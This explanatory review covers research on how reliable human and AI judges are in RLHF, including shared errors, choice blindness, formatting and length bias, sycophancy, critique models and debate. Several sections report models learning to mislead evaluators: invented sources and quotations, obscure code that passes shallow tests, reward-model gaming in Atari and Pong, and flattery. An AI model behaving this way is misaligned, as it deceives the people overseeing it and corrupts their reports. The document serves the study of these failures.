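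The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose the judges share a misconception about certain questions, so that each is right only 40% of the time. Putting 0.40 and 0.60 into the same formula gives the majority a 32% chance of being right, which is worse than a single judge. With 101 judges, the chance falls to about 2%. Voting averages out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but it makes a mistake that most judges share more likely to win.

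The overall accuracy of a panel can hide this. If a fifth of the questions involve the misconception, a single judge is right 60% of the time and five judges are right 68% of the time. The four extra judges seem worth hiring, even though they make the verdicts worse on one question in five. As the panel grows, its accuracy levels off at 80%, because it ends up right on every question except those that involve the misconception.

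Judges can share a mistake because they learned the same thing at school, or because the developer gave them all the same instructions. Another source is their beliefs about the system's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences between two courses of action depend on how capable they believe the system is, and that a little priming can change them. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A judge who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but training on that preference would teach a less capable car to take a dangerous route. A company that tells every annotator its model is highly capable could therefore bias all their verdicts in the same direction.

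Replacing the people with models doesn't solve the problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that models' outputs may be more correlated than people's because models share weights, data and training processes. Five copies of one model may be little better than one judge. Researchers have used panels that judge debates to test how independent real judges are.

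### Why training makes a shared error worse

An error that judges share does limited damage when a developer only measures a model. If one kind of wrong answer fools the judges, and 2% of the model's answers are of that kind, the error can't change the measured result by more than two percentage points. Training on the same judgments can do much more damage because it can make such answers more common.

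Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and 8% are wrong in ordinary ways. The other 2% are wrong but cite an impressive source that doesn't exist, and the judges don't look it up. The judges accept 90% of the right answers, 40% of the ordinary wrong ones and 98% of those that cite an invented source. The developer keeps the accepted answers, trains the model until it produces the three kinds in the same proportions as the accepted set, and repeats the process.

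| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judges accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 89% | 91% |
| 45 | 49% | 94% |

At first, training removes the ordinary errors and the model improves. But answers with invented sources have a small advantage over right answers in every round, and this compounds. After 45 rounds, about half the answers are wrong, yet the judges rate them more highly than ever. Real training uses different algorithms, so the number of rounds isn't meaningful in itself, but the pattern is much like the one Stiennon and colleagues found when they optimised summaries too hard against a reward model.

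Random mistakes don't have this effect, because training can exploit a mistake only when judges make it predictably. If a tired judge rejects a tenth of the right answers at random, no style of answer benefits, and the developer can compensate by collecting more data.

Wentworth was worried about an adversary searching for work that would fool the reviewer. In the example, nobody intends to deceive the judges, and the model needn't either, but rewarding whatever they approve of still amounts to a search for answers they wrongly like. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about models that do safety research. They expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being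 tested what the test is for.

Experiments with games give clear evidence of the general effect. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it and then trained a new player against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real score in the game collapsed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system learns.

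Fresh human feedback corrects the reward model's mistake in Pong because anyone watching can see that the player never tries to score. If the people are wrong too, new comparisons will repeat the mistake. For example, if every annotator believes in an invented source, asking more annotators which answer they prefer will not help. The developer needs somebody to look the source up.

### Evidence, extension and authority

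All these calculations assume there is a right answer for the annotator to find. Often there isn't one, or it is a fact about what people want. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have and argues that developers often mix them up.

In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne puts InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

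In the second role, annotators provide evidence about something the designers may have got wrong. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what a community believes or finds offensive. Designers make a mistake if they ignore good evidence of either kind. Coyne's examples include early work at Anthropic, where the researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

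In the third role, authority, annotators are entitled to a say because of whom they represent, and their decision binds the designers whether or not it is "correct". Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. He thinks it would suit a question such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but whether the model should answer is a political question.

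How to treat disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If five doctors split three to two on a dose, some of them are wrong and a vote may help. If a representative group splits 60 to 40 on whether a song lyric is offensive, the split is the result, and reducing it to "offensive" loses the information the developer wanted. It would be just as odd to give people authority over a model and then dismiss those who disagree with the company. Coyne warns that a company could claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for any harm than it is.

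Coyne's distinction helps show which roles annotators would keep if models outperformed them, though his paper isn't about that case. Their role as a source of evidence about facts is the most at risk. If the model knows more about doses than the annotator does, the annotator's disagreement is usually mistaken, as in the example with 125 objections. It is still a reason to recheck the answer, and it is more useful when the annotator has information that the model lacks, such as findings from examining the patient.

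Human evidence about preferences keeps more of its value as models improve. A model may learn to predict what people in Manchester find offensive, perhaps better than most of them can. But because the prediction is about their views, the developer still has to ask some of them to check it, and ask again as attitudes change.

Extending the designers' judgment is probably the easiest role to hand to a model. Designers can write down their principles and have a model apply them, which is how one form of AI feedback works. If the model applies the principles as the designers intended more reliably than hired contractors do, the contractors add little. The designers still have to decide what they want and check enough cases to know that the model is applying their principles correctly.

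Authority doesn't depend on skill. A parliament keeps its right to set taxes even when the treasury hires better economists. But few annotators have this kind of authority now, and Coyne argues that nobody gets it just by being hired to label data. To have it, a group of annotators has to be representative, and the developer has to agree to be bound by the group's decisions. The annotators also need to understand what they are deciding, and for that they may have to rely on explanations they can't fully check.

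A single answer can involve several of these roles, so Coyne recommends separating the questions and treating each in its own way. For example, if an answer gives the lethal dose of a painkiller, a pharmacologist or a reliable reference can check the number, and the company can decide how warm the tone should be. The public may reasonably want a say in whether a chatbot should give that number to a stranger at all, however good the model is at pharmacology.

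## Experiments on annotators judging without help

If annotators accept few of a model's wrong answers, a developer can rely on their judgments even when the model writes better than they do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its answers more accurate or just harder to fault. They had people judge answers already known to be right or wrong. Other researchers later found serious faults in how the team had trained the models, but not in how it had tested the people.

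### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answers counted as correct.

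In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions from each dataset and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. They didn't tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

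The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest unit tests. This was a reasonable imitation of what the students would check, since in a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

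| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training the model raised evaluators' approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the model was right. On the reading questions, the evaluators were only slightly more accurate than chance (50%) before the model was trained, and less accurate than chance after it was trained with the task-specific reward model. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators accepted more wrong answers to the same questions once training had changed how the model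 presented them.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people either.

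The evaluators' comments help explain what misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained version defended the same answer throughout. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up quotations whose economic statistics convinced an evaluator. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer of the obvious mistakes that students look for first. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version's program.

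When Wen and colleagues trained on the gold labels instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What was wrong with the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this work and found the faults when they read its code. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

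A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training can only make its arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full stories, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original had stayed at about 50%. In a third run they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain, but the cuts alone can't explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward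 rose, which also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that the students found hard to read. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not retrain the programming model or the reading model with the task-specific reward, nor did they rerun the human study.

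Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may have the same problem. He said the story was deliberately withheld from the reward model to imitate a person with too little time to check a long article. The original paper mentioned neither the cut-off inputs nor the withheld story. His reason for withholding the story is partly convincing, since many annotators do judge arguments without reading the source. But a developer who discovered that its model wasn't receiving the text it was answering questions about would have good reason to fix that first.

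The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The results about human evaluators are more reliable, because the evaluators did misjudge the answers they saw. With a few minutes per answer, they accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong answers, and more when a model had learned to argue without regard to the truth. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how large the effect is in a well-built system.

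### Justifying a choice they had not made

Developers often ask annotators to explain their verdicts, partly to make sure they thought about them. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests this is a weak check. Fifty people recruited through the site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and justified ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of those ten, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

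The switch was pointed out in only 9% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never did so. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure would overstate how often people defended the wrong answer, because some of their justifications described the answer they had really chosen and others were too vague to match to either. Some people may also have noticed the switches without saying so. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the switches, including nine who described them in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any at the time.

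Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. It would not corrupt a normal dataset by itself, because the software records the choice before anyone asks for a reason. The participants' original choices are a more direct concern, because they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than guessing. Those labels are unreliable, so some mismatches are probably not the participants' mistakes.

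Wu also randomly flipped labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons to test how wrong labels affect a reward model. This test did not use the participants' own errors. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were flipped. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

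Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labeling errors can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a gap of 1.1. If someone then flips 30% of the labels at random, A wins 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%, of the comparisons, and the gap falls to ln 1.5, about 0.4. A test that only checks which answer scores higher would not detect the errors. During reinforcement learning, however, the smaller gap counts for less against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer who knew about the errors could partly compensate by reducing the penalty.

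Random flips are a milder kind of label error. Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that a reward model found hardest to separate did far more damage than flipping them on the 30% it found easiest. People probably make the most mistakes on close calls, and two answers from a strong model are often a close call. Wu also trained a reward model on labels of which half were flipped, so that they contained no information. This model tended to give longer answers higher scores.

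### Length, formatting and polish

People also tend to prefer longer answers, but it is hard to tell how often this is a mistake, since a longer answer may be more complete. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how the odds of winning changed with each feature of an answer, holding the other features and the pair of models constant.

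An answer that was one standard deviation ahead in its use of bold text had 11% better odds of winning. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are small on a single vote. With 11% better odds, the answer with more bold text wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. But the effects add up when a model formats all its answers the same way. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that formats heavily, fell 48 places.

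Zilinskas and colleagues do not call all of this bias, because bold text can help a reader find the point, and the adjusted rankings did not measure ability any better when compared with outside benchmarks. They also found that bold text gave answers much less of an advantage when visitors had continued the conversation before voting. Perhaps those visitors paid more attention to the content, but they chose to continue, so they may have differed from the others in many ways.

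Specialists also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries, and the answers the clinicians preferred were systematically longer. In 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinician's choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

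The paper's title overstates these results. The clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored as more harmful 4.0% of the time. In 39% of comparisons the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other, but nearly all of those were ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally accurate has to choose on other grounds. Clarity and completeness also matter in medical advice.

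The comparisons show that a preference alone often doesn't indicate whether either answer is safe, since both may be dangerous. Separate scores for accuracy and harm would record the dangers the clinician noticed, but Elhassan and colleagues had no gold labels from outside the panel to reveal the errors the clinician missed.

### Confident wording

An annotator who doesn't know whether a claim is true has to decide whether to look it up, and the model's tone can influence that decision. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, using difficult geography questions such as what the capital of Kiribati is. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. The participants saw only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's",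 and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up themselves.

When the model's wording was strongly confident, people relied on it about 65% of the time on average (66% in English, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese). Weaker wording made people more cautious, but less so in Japanese, where the same people relied on hedged answers more than they did in English. People tend to trust a plain statement with no phrase about confidence even more than an emphatic one.

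Whether 65% is too much depends on the model. On a separate set of exam questions in English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong, compared with 38% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Trusting GPT-4o's confident answers might be sensible if a mistake would do little harm and looking things up takes time. Trusting the smaller model's 65% of the time would be reckless, but nobody can tell which model they are using from a phrase like "It's definitely".

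*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. But changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore help its existing annotators judge better by changing the explanations they read. It would also have to avoid rewarding confident wording in training, or the model would learn to stop expressing uncertainty.

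### Agreement with the judge

People also rate a model higher when it agrees with them or flatters them, which researchers call sycophancy. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one when asked which they would rather continue with. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

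In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with a measure of accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. A version told to put accuracy before agreement still had the right answer 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the model without added instructions. But when 200 people each discussed subjects such as the four-day week with one of the versions, they rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower for respect and 0.5 lower for trust on a five-point scale.

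Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant in that study chose a false answer over a true one. Their instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. More flattery didn't always help, since two versions they told to be more agreeable scored no better than the ordinary model, which was already agreeable.

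In all three papers, participants were discussing their own opinions or problems. An annotator comparing answers to a stranger's question, such as one about a quarrel with a sister, has much less reason to want the stranger flattered. The evidence therefore applies most directly to ratings from users, such as those that contributed to OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025. Hired annotators could still favour answers that match their own politics or mistaken beliefs, such as that the Moon has no gravity.

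### Specialists and more time

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through sites such as Prolific, often judge differently from specialists. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how crowd workers and trained experts scored the empathy in conversations. Median agreement across 21 aspects of empathy was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The crowd workers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects.

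Some of that gap comes from the experts' training in particular theories of empathy, which the crowd workers had never studied. A person in distress might well agree with the crowd workers. The gap is a problem for a developer who wants to apply the experts' standard, but it doesn't prove that the crowd workers were wrong about what comforts people.

Crowd workers also did worse than language models at labelling texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreeing with other human coders consistently less often. The researchers recruited 165 workers in the United States and disabled copying and pasting to discourage the use of AI. Sorting texts into categories is simpler than judging a long answer, so this result is better evidence of problems with crowd work than of how well people judge strong models.

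The best results come from mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

If each judge is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

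(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives p of about 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all of them did, and 57% of the proofs were wrong, as in the whole collection, each judge accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs. That is far better than the 30% to 48% for the students judging programs.

The true rate is probably higher than 9%, because an error that both judges miss counts as agreement. The judges also had much help. They could read an official solution when there was one and decline proofs they found too convoluted. After the first several hundred proofs, they also had a model's list of possible problems. An annotator facing a new question would have no official solution, and a developer most needs verdicts on the convoluted proofs.

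The judges differed from Wen and colleagues' evaluators in almost everything, so expertise may not explain their results. None of these studies tested the same people on the same answers with different amounts of time. The panels that supplied Wen and colleagues' gold labels had no time limit, which suggests that many of the evaluators' mistakes were avoidable, but those panels also had several members and no misleading argument to read. A useful experiment would give crowd workers and specialists the same wrong answers, with three minutes for some in each group and an hour for the rest. If the extra time helped the crowd workers as much as expertise did, a developer could save a lot of money by giving crowd workers more time instead of hiring specialists.

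More time probably helps annotators most when there is something definite to find, such as an error. GDPval's experts spent almost two hours on average grading a task for the first time, yet they agreed with one another much less often than the Olympiad judges did. They had to decide which piece of work was better, and two careful professionals can disagree about that even when neither has missed anything.

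### Older models and questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, and the one used for the reading task was wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, and it isn't clear whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of them. The students did well at judging programs with obvious mistakes, but strong models seldom make those, so the share people miss may have grown. Evaluators who see mostly good answers may also check less carefully. But newer models' answers may indicate uncertainty more often, which would help annotators decide where to look.

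A second limit is that the experiments needed gold labels, so they used questions where somebody could work out the right verdict. People had settled the reading questions by taking their time, and most of the Olympiad problems had published solutions. The results are therefore better evidence about annotators who lack time or care than about annotators who could not follow the reasoning even if they had a year.

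Human gold labels also make it hard to recognise a judge who is better than the humans who made them. GPT-5 matched the Olympiad judges' verdicts on 90.8% of the proofs, but the judges may have been wrong about some of the rest.

Computer-checked proofs could avoid both problems. Researchers could take proofs too advanced for most mathematicians to have written, introduce a false step into half of them and ask mathematicians which are sound. The gold labels would then not depend on what anyone believed. But planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, so the researchers would also need the model's failed proofs, with the first invalid step in each identified by the proof checker.

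## Experiments on annotators judging with AI help

People who judge a model's answers without help miss many errors, but they often recognise an error once somebody points it out. Researchers have therefore tried giving annotators a model as an assistant. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant writes a critique of the answer, and the annotator reads both before judging the answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the annotator decides which is right. In both cases a person makes the final judgement, whereas with AI feedback a model does.

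### Critiques of summaries

If an answer has all three Apollo 11 astronauts walking on the Moon, an annotator who reads in a critique that Michael Collins stayed in orbit has one fact to look up. But critiques can be false too, so they help only if checking them is easier than finding the answer's errors without help.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human-written critiques, then asked annotators to list every fault they could find in short summaries of stories and articles. Some annotators also saw eight critiques from the model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top, and could adopt any of them with a click.

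Annotators with AI help found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found at least one fault in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Annotators who can adopt an AI-written critique with a click may adopt bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. The help therefore increased the number of valid critiques without much change in the share that were valid. Assisted annotators still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with the source text and no time limit.

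Annotators also didn't get the full benefit of what the model could detect, because a model may give an answer a low score and still be unable to explain why. The researchers compared how well models could recognize that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer programs. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. RLHF requires people to rank critiques, but people who can't see a bug can't tell a critique that finds it from one that misses it.

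The researchers solved this by having contractors plant the bugs. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle mistake, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked the contractor to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor, who already knew what was wrong with the altered code, then ranked several critiques of it. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps.

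In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass. Most programmers could confirm this by trying it, but fewer would have thought of it themselves.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Other contractors, who were given a description of the known bug, then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

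These judges preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult.

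Neither set of bugs is a fair sample of the errors a model makes. The naturally occurring set included only bugs that an annotator had already caught, which probably favoured the human reviewers. People wrote the planted bugs, though the contractors chose them partly because a critic had missed them. Neither figure therefore shows how human reviewers and critics would compare on model errors that nobody has yet noticed.

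The researchers got closer to such errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

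This is good evidence that the original annotators had missed many errors, but it doesn't mean that 24% of the data rated flawless was bad, because the figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. There were no gold labels, so some contractors may have lowered a rating because a false critique convinced them. In the other 76% of cases the critique didn't lead to a substantial change, which is unsurprising if most of the answers were good.

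CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. To adjust this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward score and a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also invented more. They didn't know which size of bonus would produce the best training data.

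In the human-machine teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, rewrite or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

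In these teams, CriticGPT found the bugs and the contractors removed its false complaints. The contractors' work is worth paying for, because a false complaint can lead a developer to penalise a good answer. At the same rate of false complaints, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting. But they caught few of the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the assisted judgments, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might replace some human biases with new ones. If contractors accept a mistake that the critic makes every time, training can amplify it like any other shared error.

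### From CriticGPT to automatic code review

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code from a single answer. Coding models now change many files at once and produce more code than people can read carefully. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for this situation.

The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that seeing the whole project worked much better than seeing only the changed lines. OpenAI used the reviewer on every change its staff proposed, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

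OpenAI tuned this reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it caught fewer bugs. That makes sense if busy developers would soon ignore a reviewer that was often wrong. CriticGPT's contractors, by contrast, had 50 minutes and were paid to remove false complaints. But developers' reactions and edits show only whether they found the comments useful, not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

The reviewer and the system that writes the code are also part of the same model, so they may miss the same mistakes. Trębacz warned that developers could come to rely too much on the reviewer. If they read only the parts of a program that the reviewer commented on, nobody will look for the bugs it missed.

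### Debates before a human judge

A critique gives the annotator one side of the argument. In a debate, two models must each defend a different answer. They write opening arguments and reply to each other, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge chooses an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed this in 2018, hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. For example, if one model argues that the Moon has no gravity, the other can mention the film of an Apollo 15 astronaut dropping a hammer and a feather, and the judge then has to assess only that evidence.

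Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong and no other model argues against it. This is similar to asking a chatbot to justify what it has just said.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single advocate when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Part of the benefit in the other studies may therefore have come from the quotations rather than from judges weighing the arguments better.

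Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment and asked them about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. In the debate version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

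| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three rises after debate were statistically significant, but participants in the debate version started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. So roughly half of the 16-point improvement may not have come from recognising the better argument. The group with a single advocate started near 50% and couldn't have improved in this way.

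The comparison also puts the single advocate at a disadvantage, because it defended each of the two statements equally often. Someone who always believed it would have been right half the time. A real model usually argues for an answer it has chosen, and a good model is right much more than half the time. The experiment shows that people couldn't reliably tell when a lone advocate was wrong, but not that they would be right only half the time when a strong model explains its own answers.

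Voting helped because, after the debate, participants were right more often than not. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little more, because among people who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. A developer that wants several opinions on a debate could therefore collect them separately, without holding a meeting.

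When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is accurate about who improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after debate than the people were. The better models also had less to gain from a debate because they already answered most questions correctly.

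The researchers tried to put models in the participants' position by instructing the models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4, given this instruction, was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after. This is weak evidence that models are worse than people at changing their minds, because the model may have kept the belief only because it was told to, and the human participants had no such instruction.

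### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported a result that seems to contradict Carro and colleagues', but its debates worked differently. One model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. Another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an assigned answer, and the single advocate used for comparison also argued for its own solution.

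Debate beat the single advocate in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right ones they rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

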